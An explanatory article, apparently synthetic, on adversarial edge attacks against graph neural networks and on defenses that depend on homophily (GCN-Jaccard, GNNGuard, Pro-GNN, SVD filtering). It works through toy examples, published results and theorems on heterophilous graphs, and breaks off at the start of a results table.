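# The homophily assumption in graph neural network defenses and its failure on heterophilous graphs

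## Graph neural networks, homophily and attacks on edges

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which consist of nodes, such as people, web pages or research papers, and edges that join some of them. In node classification, each node has a list of numbers, called its features, and belongs to one of several classes. The model learns from a few nodes whose classes are known and predicts the classes of the rest, using each node's own features and those of the nodes linked to it. On many graphs, using the links makes a GNN more accurate than a classifier that uses only each node's own features. It also creates a weakness, because an attacker who cannot alter a node's features may still be able to add or remove its edges.

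Many defenses against attacks on edges rely on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label or have similar features. If genuine edges join similar nodes and an attacker's edges join dissimilar ones, a defender can delete edges between dissimilar nodes and lose few genuine ones. In a heterophilous graph, linked nodes mostly have different labels, so the same rule may delete many of the genuine edges.

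### How a GNN classifies a node

Citation networks are the standard example. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) uses citation networks in which each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. A node's features record which words the paper contains, and its class is the paper's subject. Training used the features of every paper but the labels of only twenty per class.

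A toy version has six papers, three about machine learning (A, B and C) and three about databases (D, E and F). Each paper has a single feature, which runs from +1 (only machine-learning vocabulary) to −1 (only database vocabulary). A and C score +1, and D, E and F score −1. B scores −0.2 because it discusses data storage a good deal. Seven citations connect the papers: A–B, A–C, B–C, D–E, D–F, E–F and, across the two subjects, C–D.

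The graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling introduced, processes such a graph in layers. One layer takes a weighted average over a node and its neighbors, then applies a learned map to the result. For a node v:

r′(v) = σ( W · Σ r(u) / √((d(v) + 1)(d(u) + 1)) )

The sum runs over v itself and all its neighbors. r(u) is the current list of numbers for node u (at the start, its features), r′(v) is the new list for v, and d(u) is the degree of u, the number of edges at u. The square root reduces the weight of neighbors that have many links of their own. The weights do not sum to exactly one, so the result is only approximately an average. W is a matrix adjusted during training, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Two layers carry information two steps along the edges, and the last layer's output becomes a probability for each class. Schemes in which nodes repeatedly combine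 their own numbers with their neighbors' are called message passing.

The toy graph shows why this helps. Here we omit the learned map, take a plain average, and classify a paper as "machine learning" if its number is positive. Paper B's own feature is −0.2, which would put it in the wrong class. Averaging that with the features of its neighbors A and C gives (−0.2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.6, which is correct. This works because A and C are in the same class as B.

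### Measuring homophily

The usual measure is the homophily ratio h, the share of edges whose two ends have the same label. Six of the seven citations in the toy graph link papers on the same subject, so h = 6/7, or about 0.86.

The meaning of h depends on the number of classes. *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (Platonov, Babenko and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a graph in which every node has exactly one neighbor in each class. Such a graph has no homophily, yet h equals 1 divided by the number of classes, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.1 for ten. Random wiring gives the same value on average when the classes are equal in size. An h of 0.53 therefore indicates strong homophily in a graph with seven classes but almost none in a graph with two.

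Unequal classes raise the chance level further. If nine tenths of edge ends belong to one class and one tenth to another, random wiring produces h of about 0.82. Platonov and colleagues recommend a corrected measure, adjusted homophily, equal to (h − s)/(1 − s), where s is the share of same-label edges that random wiring would produce given the classes and degrees. It is 1 for perfect homophily and about 0 for random wiring. The toy graph, with s = 0.5, scores 0.71. On real data, *Beyond Fixed Features* (Maji, Gaur and Durai, 2026) reports nearly the same h for two citation networks, 0.810 for Cora and 0.802 for Pubmed, but adjusted values of 0.771 and 0.686. Work on attacks and defenses mostly reports plain h, which is usable if the chance level is reported with it.

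The measure h describes labels. Feature homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to have similar features, is a separate property, and nodes with the same label can have quite different features. Papers B and C, for example, share a label, but their features differ by 1.2 on a scale of length 2. This distinction matters for pruning defenses, which delete or down-weight edges between nodes they score as dissimilar. A defender does not know most of the labels, so these defenses typically have to score similarity using features or values computed from them. A graph's h is therefore only indirect evidence of how many genuine edges such a defense would remove.

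A plain GCN's accuracy depends heavily on the label pattern, as *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (Zhu, Heimann and colleagues, 2020) shows. The paper compares GNNs with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that uses a node's own features and ignores the edges, on synthetic citation graphs with different values of h. At h = 0.7, the GCN classified 84.5% of nodes correctly and the MLP 71.7%. At h = 0.1, the GCN fell to 37.1%, while the MLP barely changed, at 74.9%. Averaging over neighbors of other classes had made the GCN far less accurate than a model that ignores the graph. The MLP is also a useful baseline for defenses. Attacks on edges can't affect it, so a defended GNN that scores below it would have done better to discard the graph.

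Neighbors with different labels can still be informative. Platonov and colleagues distinguish heterophilous graphs in which edges run between particular pairs of classes, so that a neighbor's label is a good predictor of a node's own, from those in which a neighbor's label gives no information about it. These two kinds of graph can have the same homophily ratio.

### Homophilous and heterophilous graphs

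Citation and friendship networks are usually homophilous, because papers mostly cite papers in their own field and friends tend to resemble each other in age or political belief. Food webs and most dating networks are heterophilous, because their edges join predators to prey and men to women. Fraud is the most important example for security. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) notes that a fraudulent account's usual neighbors are the normal accounts it has cheated. *A Survey on Learning from Graphs with Heterophily* (Gong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that automated accounts on social networks also tend to link to human users rather than to other bots. Dissimilar neighbors are therefore normal in some of the networks where one would most expect an adversary.

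Eight datasets recur in the research on attacks and defenses. The figures for the first five come from *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2022), and those for the last three come from Gong and colleagues. The chance level is 1 divided by the number of classes.

| Dataset | Nodes and edges stand for | Nodes | Edges | Classes | h | Chance level |
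|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | papers, citations | 2,485 | 5,069 | 7 | 0.804 | 0.14 |
| Citeseer | papers, citations | 2,110 | 3,668 | 6 | 0.736 | 0.17 |
| Pubmed | papers, citations | 19,717 | 44,324 | 3 | 0.802 | 0.33 |
| FB100 | students, Facebook friendships | 2,032 | 78,733 | 2 | 0.531 | 0.50 |
| Snap Patents (sample) | patents, citations | 4,562 | 12,103 | 5 | 0.134 | 0.20 |
| Chameleon | Wikipedia pages, links | 2,277 | 36,101 | 5 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
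| Squirrel | Wikipedia pages, links | 5,201 | 217,073 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Actor | actors, appearance on the same Wikipedia page | 7,600 | 33,544 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Counts differ slightly between papers; Kipf and Welling's version of Cora, for instance, has 2,708 nodes. The Snap Patents graph is a small sample of a network of 2.9 million patents. Gong and colleagues list an h of 0.07 for the full network, so the sample is somewhat less heterophilous. Chameleon and Squirrel contain duplicate nodes, which affects the test results.

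The three citation networks of papers have homophily far above chance. The literature tends to call the other five graphs heterophilous, but only Snap Patents is clearly below its chance level. The remaining four are within about 0.03 of their chance levels, so if their classes are of roughly equal size, knowing that two nodes are linked gives almost no information about whether they share a label. Zhu et al. (2022) call graphs of this kind "weakly heterophilous". More than three quarters of the edges in Chameleon, Squirrel and Actor still join different classes, because each graph has five classes. In FB100, slightly under half of the edges do.

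### Attacks on edges

A structural attack adds or removes edges to make a GNN misclassify nodes, for example by creating fake friendships on a social network. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) were the first to study such attacks on graphs with node features, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. They distinguish structural attacks from feature attacks, which alter the nodes' own data. The attacker may change the edges of the node it wants misclassified (a direct attack) or only those of other nodes nearby (an influencer attack). In an influencer attack, a fraudster might hijack some accounts to change the prediction for another. A graph injection attack adds new nodes, with features and links the attacker chooses, and leaves the existing nodes and edges unchanged.

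In the toy graph, one false citation is enough to change a paper's predicted class. The average over paper C and its neighbors A, B and D is (1 + 1 − 0.2 − 1)/4 = 0.2, which correctly places C in machine learning. Adding an edge from C to the database paper E lowers the average to −0.04, so C changes class. With the GCN's weights, the value falls from 0.23 to −0.04, and C's class changes as well. The added edge lowers the homophily ratio from 0.86 to 0.75.

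The budget, the number of changes an attacker may make, varies widely between studies. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, allow between one and five changes for each node under attack. Zhu and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, allow as many changes as the node has edges, and for attacks on the whole graph they allow 20% of its edge count. A budget is best judged relative to the node's degree. One edge moved C because C had only three neighbors, and Ngo and colleagues likewise find that, on real graphs, the nodes with the most edges were much harder to flip than those with few, even without any defense. They argue that the usual way of choosing targets under-represents high-degree nodes and so makes attacks look stronger than they are.

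Attacks differ in timing and aim. An evasion attack alters the graph after training, so a model that learned from the clean graph has to classify nodes on the altered one. A poisoning attack alters the graph before training, so the model learns from the altered version. Zügner and colleagues regard poisoning as the more realistic threat in node classification, because the model usually trains on the same graph whose remaining nodes it must classify. A targeted attack is meant to change the prediction for a chosen node, while an untargeted attack is meant to lower accuracy across the whole graph.

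In most of these studies, the attacker knows the graph and the training labels but not the model. The attacker therefore trains a surrogate model to stand in for the real one, uses it to find damaging changes, and relies on those changes carrying over to the real model. Two attacks of this type appear in most of the experiments.

Nettack, a targeted attack by Zügner and colleagues, uses a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function σ as its surrogate. At each step, it makes the one change that most favors a wrong class over the right one for the target node, until the budget runs out. It rejects any change that would noticeably disturb the graph's degree distribution.

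Metattack, which Zügner and Günnemann presented in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019), is an untargeted poisoning attack. It estimates how each possible edge change would affect the surrogate's error after training, makes the most damaging change, and repeats. With changes amounting to 5% of the edges in Citeseer, it lowered a GCN's accuracy below that of a baseline that used only the nodes' features.

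Neither surrogate contains a defense, so a defense that stops Nettack or Metattack has only been shown to work against an attacker who did not know about it. This is a weaker result than it may seem, because an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defense, can avoid whatever the defense detects.

A pruning defense that deletes every edge whose ends differ by more than 1.5 would remove the false citation C–E from the toy graph. C's average would rise to 0.6, putting C back in the right class. The rule would also delete the genuine citation C–D, but C is classified correctly without it. The same rule can do more damage where dissimilar neighbors are normal. If all of a fraudster's genuine links lead to honest customers, it may leave that node with no edges.

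## The case for deleting edges between dissimilar nodes

Deleting edges whose ends differ too much is a sensible defense if four premises hold:

1. The attack edges that do real damage join dissimilar nodes.
2. Genuine edges mostly join similar nodes, so deleting the exceptions costs little accuracy.
3. Node features show which nodes are similar.
4. The attacker does not adapt to the defense.

If these premises hold, a defender could undo most of an attack with little harm, without knowing which edges are false. But each premise can fail separately. If damaging attack edges can join similar nodes, pruning leaves those edges in place. If many genuine edges join dissimilar nodes, pruning lowers clean accuracy (accuracy on the graph before any attack). If features are a poor guide to similarity, the defender both misses attack edges and deletes useful ones.

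Whether the argument needs premise 4 depends on how one reads premise 1. On a strong reading, an edge between similar nodes can never do much harm, so an attacker would gain nothing from knowing about the defense, and premise 4 would be unnecessary. On a weaker reading, the attacks that researchers have studied happen to connect dissimilar nodes, and the defense works only as long as attackers keep doing so. The early evidence supports only the weaker reading, because it comes from attacks that were not designed to evade a pruning defense.

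### The observation behind the argument

The argument grew out of an experiment by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*. They used Nettack to attack a paper in Cora-ML, a version of the Cora citation network, that a GCN had classified correctly with high confidence. After the attack, the GCN misclassified the paper with a confidence of 0.998. They then let the GCN learn a weight for every edge during training and changed nothing else. On the same attacked graph, it classified the paper correctly with a confidence of 0.912.

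The learned weights suggested why. Training had given low weights to most of the edges between the target and papers that shared no words with it, and the attack had added all of those edges. Wu and colleagues concluded that a defender could delete such edges before training instead of learning weights for them.

They saw the same pattern when Nettack attacked a paper in Cora-ML that had three neighbors. Nettack removed the paper's link to a fairly similar paper and added links to two papers that shared no words with it. It could also have changed the paper's own features, but it changed none. All the attacks they examined tended to add edges rather than remove them, and to link the target to nodes with different features and labels. They argue that an added edge brings a whole new list of features into the target's average, while a change to one feature affects only one entry. The more the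 new neighbor differs from the target, the further the average moves.

These were targeted attacks, but *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review with its own experiments, found a similar pattern in the untargeted attack Metattack. With a budget of 25% of Cora's edges, Metattack added 981 edges and deleted 287. In attacks with a 5% budget, most of the added edges joined nodes with very dissimilar features and different labels, and most of the deleted edges had joined similar nodes with the same label.

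This is good evidence about what these attacks do on citation networks, but weaker evidence about attacks in general. On a strongly homophilous graph, most of a node's neighbors share its label, so adding a link to another class is an obvious way to mislead the model. Adding such links may not be the best attack on a graph where they are normal.

### GCN-Jaccard

The defense that Wu and colleagues proposed, usually called GCN-Jaccard, has three steps:

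1. For each edge, compute the Jaccard index of the two nodes' features. For papers with word lists, this is the number of words that both papers contain, divided by the number that at least one of them contains.
2. Delete every edge whose index is at or below a threshold.
3. Train an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph.

The index is J(u, v) = M₁₁ / (M₀₁ + M₁₀ + M₁₁), where M₁₁ counts the features that both nodes have and M₀₁ and M₁₀ count those that only one has. Features that neither node has don't count. The index runs from 0 (no shared features) to 1 (identical features). Wu and colleagues used a threshold of 0, so they deleted an edge only if its two nodes shared no features.

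Step 1 relies on premise 3, that features reveal similarity. Step 2 relies on premise 1 to catch the attack and on premise 2 to limit the harm from deleting edges. The fixed threshold relies on premise 4, since an attacker who knows the threshold can look for nodes whose similarity is just above it.

Suppose paper T is about machine learning and has four genuine neighbors. Three (N1, N2 and N3) are also about machine learning, and N4 is about databases, so three quarters of T's genuine edges join papers with the same label. An attacker adds a citation between T and another database paper, X. The vocabulary has four machine-learning words (neural, gradient, kernel, training) and five database words (index, query, schema, transaction, join). Each paper's score is its number of machine-learning words minus its number of database words.

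| Paper | Class | Words | Score | Jaccard index with T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | machine learning | neural, gradient, index | +1 | – |
| N1 | machine learning | neural, gradient | +2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| N2 | machine learning | gradient, kernel, index | +1 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| N3 | machine learning | neural, training | +2 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| N4 | databases | index, query, schema | −3 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| X (attack) | databases | query, schema, transaction, join | −4 | 0/7 = 0 |

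As before, T counts as a machine-learning paper if the plain average over it and its neighbors is positive. Before the attack, the average is (1 + 2 + 1 + 2 − 3)/5 = 0.6, so T is classified correctly. The attack's edge to X lowers the average to about −0.17, and T changes class. GCN-Jaccard with a threshold of 0 deletes only the edge to X, which returns the average to 0.6.

A stricter threshold does no harm here. At 0.20, the rule also deletes the genuine edge to N4, and the average rises to 1.5. At 0.25, it deletes the edge to N3 as well, and the average is still 1.33. This illustrates premise 2, that when most neighbors agree, a node can lose a few of them and may even benefit from losing the ones that disagree. For real graphs, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a clean graph may contain a few edges between papers with nothing in common, but they found that deleting these edges did little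 harm and sometimes improved the prediction.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Resisting Graph Adversarial Attack via Cooperative Homophilous Augmentation*, give premise 2 a mathematical form. They use a simplified GNN without nonlinear functions, on a graph where all nodes have the same degree and features are a noisy version of the label. They then compare two quantities: how much a node loses when the defender wrongly deletes an edge to its own class, and how much it gains when the defender deletes an edge to another class. For two classes, let D be the share of a node's edges that lead to its own class minus the share that lead to the other. Their formula for the ratio of loss to gain then simplifies to

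(1 − D) / (1 + D)

If 80% of a node's edges lead to its own class, D is 0.6 and the ratio is 0.25, so the defender can make up to four wrong deletions for each correct one before the losses outweigh the gains. However, the result depends on homophily. If only 20% do, D is −0.6 and the ratio is 4, so each wrong deletion cancels four correct ones. Zhu, Wu and colleagues restrict their claim to homophilous graphs, which they regard as the common case.

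They are less satisfied with premise 3, because they think comparing features alone ignores how the two nodes connect to the rest of the graph and so leads to biased judgments. Their defense, designed against graph injection attacks, compares the class probabilities that a GCN predicts for the two nodes. It deletes some of the edges whose ends seem to belong to different classes, retrains the GCN on the resulting graph, and repeats. This replaces premise 3 with the assumption that the GCN's predictions are good enough to start from, but it still relies on premises 1 and 2, as GCN-Jaccard does.

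### GNNGuard

GCN-Jaccard makes one decision about each edge before training. GNNGuard (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) instead reassesses the edges at every layer of the network, in four steps, and can be added to most GNNs that use message passing. Zhang and Zitnik cite the finding that the most damaging attacks link nodes with different features and labels, and they state the hypothesis that similar nodes are more likely to interact than dissimilar ones.

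**Similarity.** For each edge, GNNGuard computes the cosine similarity of the two nodes' current lists of numbers:

s(u, v) = r(u) · r(v) / (‖r(u)‖ ‖r(v)‖)

The numerator adds up the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The value is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if no position is nonzero in both. In the first layer, the lists are the nodes' features, so this is premise 3 again. In later layers, they also include information from neighbors, and possibly from the attacker's nodes.

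**Normalized weights.** GNNGuard turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1 around each node. If node u has n neighbors with nonzero similarity, it gives itself a weight of 1/(n + 1) and divides the rest among its neighbors in proportion to their similarity:

w(u, v) = [s(u, v) / Σ s(u, v′)] · n/(n + 1)

The sum is over all of u's neighbors v′. Dissimilar neighbors therefore have little influence even if their edges are not deleted, which is useful if premise 1 is true.

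The weight w(u, v) usually differs from w(v, u) because u and v have different neighbors. GNNGuard uses a small learned function to turn the two weights into a number between 0 and 1, and deletes the edge if that number is below a threshold, which Zhang and Zitnik set at 0.5. Deletion relies on premises 1 and 2, as it does in GCN-Jaccard.

**Layer memory.** Deleting many edges at once can make training unstable. GNNGuard therefore blends each layer's weights with those of the layer before:

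final weight in layer k = m · (final weight in layer k − 1) + (1 − m) · (pruned weight in layer k)

The model learns m, a number between 0 and 1, during training. In the first layer, m is 0 because there are no earlier weights to retain.

In the example, T's cosine similarities to papers N1 to N4 are 0.82, 0.67, 0.41 and 0.33, and its similarity to X is 0. The weights are 0.29, 0.24, 0.15 and 0.12 for N1 to N4, 0 for X, and 0.20 for T itself. The weighted average of the scores is 0.96, compared with 0.6 for the plain average over the genuine neighbors. Before any pruning, GNNGuard has removed X's influence and reduced that of N4, the genuine neighbor from the other class.

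The method implicitly relies on premise 4 because no step accounts for an attacker who deliberately chooses similar nodes. Zhang and Zitnik address the dependence on feature homophily with a version for heterophilous graphs that compares structural roles (a node's position in the local pattern of links) instead of features.

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) report in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* that GNNGuard's released code differs from the published algorithm. The code disables the learned pruning function and deletes every edge with a cosine similarity below 0.1. Experiments that use this code therefore test a method closer to GCN-Jaccard than the GNNGuard paper suggests, because both methods apply a fixed similarity threshold, although GNNGuard applies it again at each layer.

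### Pro-GNN

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, treat the defense as a problem of reconstructing the clean graph. Let A be the adjacency matrix of the attacked graph, with a 1 for each pair of linked nodes and a 0 for every other pair. Their method, Pro-GNN, learns a new symmetric matrix S, whose entries can take any value between 0 and 1, while it trains a GNN on S. It looks for the S and the GNN parameters that minimize

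‖A − S‖² + α‖S‖₁ + β‖S‖∗ + γ·L + λ·F

The first term keeps S close to the graph that the defender received. The second favors a graph with few edges. The third, the sum of the singular values of S, favors a graph with a simple overall pattern. L is the GNN's error on the training labels. F is the feature-smoothness term, and it is the part that relies on feature homophily:

F = ½ Σ S(u, v) · ‖x(u)/√d(u) − x(v)/√d(v)‖²

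Here x(u) is node u's feature list, d(u) is its degree in the learned graph, and the sum runs over all pairs of nodes. Each edge adds to F its weight times the squared difference between its ends' features, after an adjustment for degree. Lowering the weights of edges between dissimilar nodes therefore reduces F most. In the example, without the degree adjustment, a full-strength edge from T adds 1, 2, 3 and 4 to F for N1 to N4, and 7 for X.

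Training alternates between the graph and the model. Pro-GNN starts with S equal to A, then repeats these steps:

1. Adjust S slightly to reduce the first term, L and F.
2. Shrink the singular values of S, and then its individual entries, toward zero.
3. Make S symmetric and bring its entries back into the range from 0 to 1.
4. Train the GNN on the new S for a few rounds.

The feature-smoothness term relies on premises 1 and 3 in the same way as the two pruning rules, but it applies premise 2 less strictly. It penalizes edges between dissimilar nodes without forbidding them, and L counteracts this penalty when removing an edge would increase the error on the training labels. This protection is limited, since Jin and colleagues train on the labels of only 10% of the nodes. On premise 4, they assume that attacks break the properties of clean graphs, and they don't consider an attacker who tries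 to preserve them.

### Filtering by singular values

The third term in Pro-GNN's objective comes from a different line of defense, which doesn't compare nodes. *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* (Entezari, Al-Sayouri et al., 2020) uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a singular value that measures its strength. In an adjacency matrix, patterns with large singular values tend to describe the graph's broad structure, such as big communities, and those with small values describe local detail. Entezari and colleagues keep only the ten strongest patterns in each of the adjacency and feature matrices, then train a GCN on the result.

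Entezari and colleagues assume that an attack shows up in the small singular values, because Nettack changes only a few edges around one node. In their experiments, the attacker may make d + 2 changes to a target with d neighbors. If all are edge changes at the target, they form a star-shaped pattern whose largest singular value is √(d + 2), or 3 for a node with seven neighbors. If the graph's tenth-largest singular value is greater than that, keeping only the ten largest singular values and their vectors should discard most of the attack. The filter may miss attacks on nodes with very many neighbors, but such nodes are rare. Entezari and colleagues estimate that they make up only about 0.1% of the nodes in Citeseer.

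SVD filtering does not require similar nodes to link to each other. Suppose a dating network links each of three men to each of three women. The homophily ratio is 0, and GCN-Jaccard could delete every edge if the men's and women's features had nothing in common. But the adjacency matrix consists of only two patterns, so a filter that keeps ten patterns leaves it unchanged. SVD filtering therefore does not depend on premises 1 to 3. However, it can discard important local detail in the genuine graph, and with clean data it lowered accuracy for the nodes under study from 83% to 80% on Citeseer and from 82% to 76% on Cora-ML.

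It still depends on premise 4, as Entezari and colleagues showed by building an attack that alters the large singular values instead. With the filter in place, a GCN classified 64% of the Citeseer targets correctly under Nettack, but only 31% under the new attack. They add that the new attack visibly changes the graph's degree distribution. When they restricted it to changes that preserve the distribution, its effects moved back to the small singular values.

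### Early results on homophilous graphs

These defenses became popular because of their results in the original papers, from 2019 and 2020. Those results are now mainly of historical interest, because every attack on a similarity-based defense in those papers was designed without taking that defense into account.

Wu and colleagues attacked 40 nodes in each of two citation networks with four different methods. Without a defense, the GCN classified at most 5% of them correctly. With GCN-Jaccard, it classified 60% to 78% correctly on Cora-ML and 78% to 83% on Citeseer. Clean accuracy barely changed, from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. Wu and colleagues took the similar gains as a sign that the defense does not depend on the type of attack, but all four attacks sought the same kind of edge, so the results are weak evidence that it would work against attacks that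 seek other kinds.

GNNGuard did better than GCN-Jaccard in Zhang and Zitnik's tests. When Nettack changed as many edges as each target node had neighbors, a GCN with GNNGuard classified 70.5% of targets correctly on Cora and 72.0% on Citeseer, compared with 52.5% and 43.5% for GCN-Jaccard and 25.0% and 17.5% for an undefended GCN. Zhang and Zitnik say GNNGuard restores accuracy to about its level before the attack, which they give as 82.6% on Cora and 72.1% on Citeseer. However, those figures are for the clean datasets as a whole, while the model had classified every target correctly before the attack, so the attack on Citeseer still succeeded against more than a quarter of the targets. On clean graphs, GNNGuard changed the GCN's accuracy by less than two percentage points.

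An experiment on a larger citation network also tested which parts of GNNGuard matter. The undefended GCN classified 23.5% of targets correctly. GNNGuard reached 35.0% without pruning, 40.5% without the layer memory and 42.5% with both. Most of the benefit came from weighting and deleting edges by similarity, the steps that depend most on the four premises.

Jin and colleagues compared several defenses against Metattack with a budget of 25% of the edges. They also ran a GCN with all edges removed. This baseline uses only node features, so its results are the same on the clean and attacked graphs.

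| Accuracy (%) | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, attacked | Pubmed, clean | Pubmed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defense | 83.5 | 47.5 | 72.0 | 56.9 | 87.2 | 75.5 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 82.1 | 60.8 | 72.1 | 59.9 | 87.1 | 83.7 |
| SVD filtering | 80.6 | 52.1 | 70.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Pro-GNN without feature smoothness | 83.4 | 56.5 | 73.3 | 66.4 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
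| Pro-GNN | 83.0 | 69.7 | 73.3 | 69.0 | 87.3 | 86.8 |
| Features only | 62.1 | 62.1 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

GCN-Jaccard beat the undefended GCN on all three attacked graphs but scored below the features-only baseline on each, so at this budget a defender would have done better to discard the graph. Pro-GNN was the only defense to beat that baseline on every graph. Its feature-smoothness term added 13 percentage points on Cora but almost nothing on Pubmed, where nearly all of the gain came from the other terms.

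The figures depend heavily on the setup. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* uses the same attack, budget and proportion of training nodes, but reports 72.5% accuracy for GCN-Jaccard on Citeseer rather than 59.9%, which would put it well above the features-only baseline.

GNNGuard's good results on homophilous graphs have held up in more recent tests with standard attacks, including the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues. But when Mujkanovic and colleagues designed adaptive attacks specifically for seven popular defenses, including all four described here, most of the seven did little or no better than an undefended GCN.

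## Whether effective attacks must connect dissimilar nodes

The evidence for premise 1 so far shows what Nettack and similar attacks did on citation networks, but not whether an attacker had any effective alternative. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu et al., 2022) proves two theorems about a simplified GNN and compares them with Nettack's behavior on five real graphs. On homophilous graphs, the results support premise 1, as long as "dissimilar" means "having different labels". On heterophilous graphs, whether an effective attack must connect nodes with different labels depends on how many neighbors each of the two nodes has.

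### The simplified setting

There are k classes. A node's features are its label plus a constant, so all nodes in a class have identical features. A share h of each node's neighbors belongs to its own class, and the rest are split equally among the other k − 1 classes. The training nodes, the target and their direct neighbors all have the same degree, d.

The GNN is linear and has two layers. Each layer takes a plain average over a node and its neighbors, and a learned matrix then turns the result into a score for each class. In this evasion attack, the attacker adds or removes one edge after training. This section calls the node at the other end of that edge the "partner" (Zhu and colleagues call it the gambit node). The partner has degree g, and the GNN classifies it correctly.

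The attack loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class. It starts at −1, and the GNN misclassifies the target once the loss rises above 0. Zhu and colleagues count a change as effective if it raises this loss, so an effective attack need not change the prediction.

### Homophilous graphs

Theorem 1 covers graphs where the homophily h is at least 1/k, the level expected by chance with k classes. In these graphs, changing an edge raises the attack loss only if it makes the graph more heterophilous, either by adding an edge between nodes of different classes or by removing one between nodes of the same class. The theorem also states that changing the target node's own edges does more damage than changing edges one step further away.

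The proof works out how much averaging weakens the class signal. In the raw features, the entry for a node's own class exceeds the entry for any other class by a fixed amount. After one layer, the gap for a node of degree g is the original gap times

m(g) = [k − 1 + g(hk − 1)] / [(k − 1)(g + 1)]

A new partner then reaches the target by two routes. Its own features enter the target's average in the first layer, and a share 1/(d + 1) of that contribution survives the second. Its neighborhood average arrives in the second layer and carries a class signal of m(g). The direction of the combined effect depends on the sign of

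m(g) + 1/(d + 1)

If this sum is positive, connecting the target to a node from its own class helps the GNN, and connecting it to a node from another class misleads the GNN. Removing an edge has the opposite effect. The first part of Theorem 1 covers the case where h is at least 1/k. In that case hk − 1 is zero or more, so m(g) is positive for every g and the sum is positive too.

Zhu and colleagues point out that the converse is false, since a change can reduce homophily without being an effective attack. The toy citation graph from the first section shows, relatedly, that a change can reduce homophily without changing a prediction. Adding a false citation between papers A and D lowers h from 0.86 to 0.75, just as the attack on C did. But A's average only falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and D's only rises from −0.5 to −0.2, so both papers keep their correct classes. A defender therefore can't assume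 that an edge between different classes is harmful.

Theorem 1 allows removals as well as additions, but real attacks mostly add edges. *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation using an even simpler model, in which a node takes the majority label of its neighbors. If n₁ neighbors belong to the majority class and n₂ to another, the model's confidence is n₁/(n₁ + n₂). With three majority neighbors and one opposing neighbor, confidence is 0.75. Removing a majority neighbor lowers it to 0.67, while adding an opposing neighbor lowers it to 0.60. For small changes in edge weight, adding always lowers confidence more than removing when n₁ is greater than n₂.

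The same formula helps explain why nodes with many neighbors are harder to attack. If 30 neighbors share a node's label and 10 don't, confidence again starts at 0.75, but adding one neighbor with a different label only lowers it to 0.73. This is a second reason to believe premise 1 on homophilous graphs, but not on heterophilous ones, because the argument assumes that a node's neighbors mostly share its label.

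### Heterophilous graphs

When h is below 1/k, m(g) can be negative, and an attack between nodes of the same class can work. The small dating network from the previous section, in which each of three men is linked to each of three women, shows how. If every man has a feature of +1 and every woman −1, then after one layer each man's value is (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5 and each woman's is +0.5, so the signs have switched. The second layer switches them back, and each man ends at (−0.5 + 3 × 0.5)/4 = 0.25.

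Adding a link between two of the men lowers their final values from 0.25 to 0.22. In the second layer, each man now receives the other's first-layer value, which is negative because it mostly reflects the other man's links to women. One such link isn't enough to change a prediction, but it weakens the correct one while making the graph more homophilous.

Theorem 2 states when this happens:

- If the target's degree d is at most k − 2, only changes that increase heterophily raise the attack loss, whatever the partner's degree.
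- If d is larger but the partner's degree g is below (d + 2)(k − 1)/(d − k + 2), the same is true.
- If g is at or above that value, only changes that reduce heterophily raise the attack loss, provided that h is below [g(d − k + 2) − (d + 2)(k − 1)] / [(d + 1)kg].

Adding an edge to a node of the same class reduces heterophily, as does removing an edge to a node of another class. The limit on h is always below 1/k, so this case never overlaps with the case in Theorem 1.

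With five classes and a target that has ten neighbors, a heterophily-reducing attack can work only if the partner's degree is at least 12 × 4/7, or about 6.9. The partner therefore needs at least seven neighbors, and even then h must be very low.

| Partner's degree | Heterophily-reducing attacks work if h is below |
|---|---|
| 6 or less | never |
| 7 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.084 |
| 50 | 0.110 |
| 100 | 0.119 |
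| no limit | 0.127 |

With five classes, the chance level of h is 0.20. A graph with an h of 0.15 falls below that level and is heterophilous, but an attacker would still have to add links between different classes.

For each degree, the theorems also don't apply at one value of h, which is 0.12 in this example. At that value, averaging cancels the class signal completely, so the GNN has nothing to learn from.

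### What Nettack did on real graphs

To test the theorems, Zhu and colleagues ran Nettack with a budget of one edge per target. They drew three sets of 60 random targets on each graph and counted the effective attacks on targets that the surrogate, a GCN, had classified correctly beforehand. They then checked whether each attack had increased heterophily, first using the nodes' true labels and then using the labels the surrogate predicted on the clean graph. The last column below, calculated from h, gives the share of edges in the clean graph that join different classes.

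| Graph | h | Effective attacks | Increased heterophily, true labels | Increased heterophily, predicted labels | Genuine edges joining different classes |
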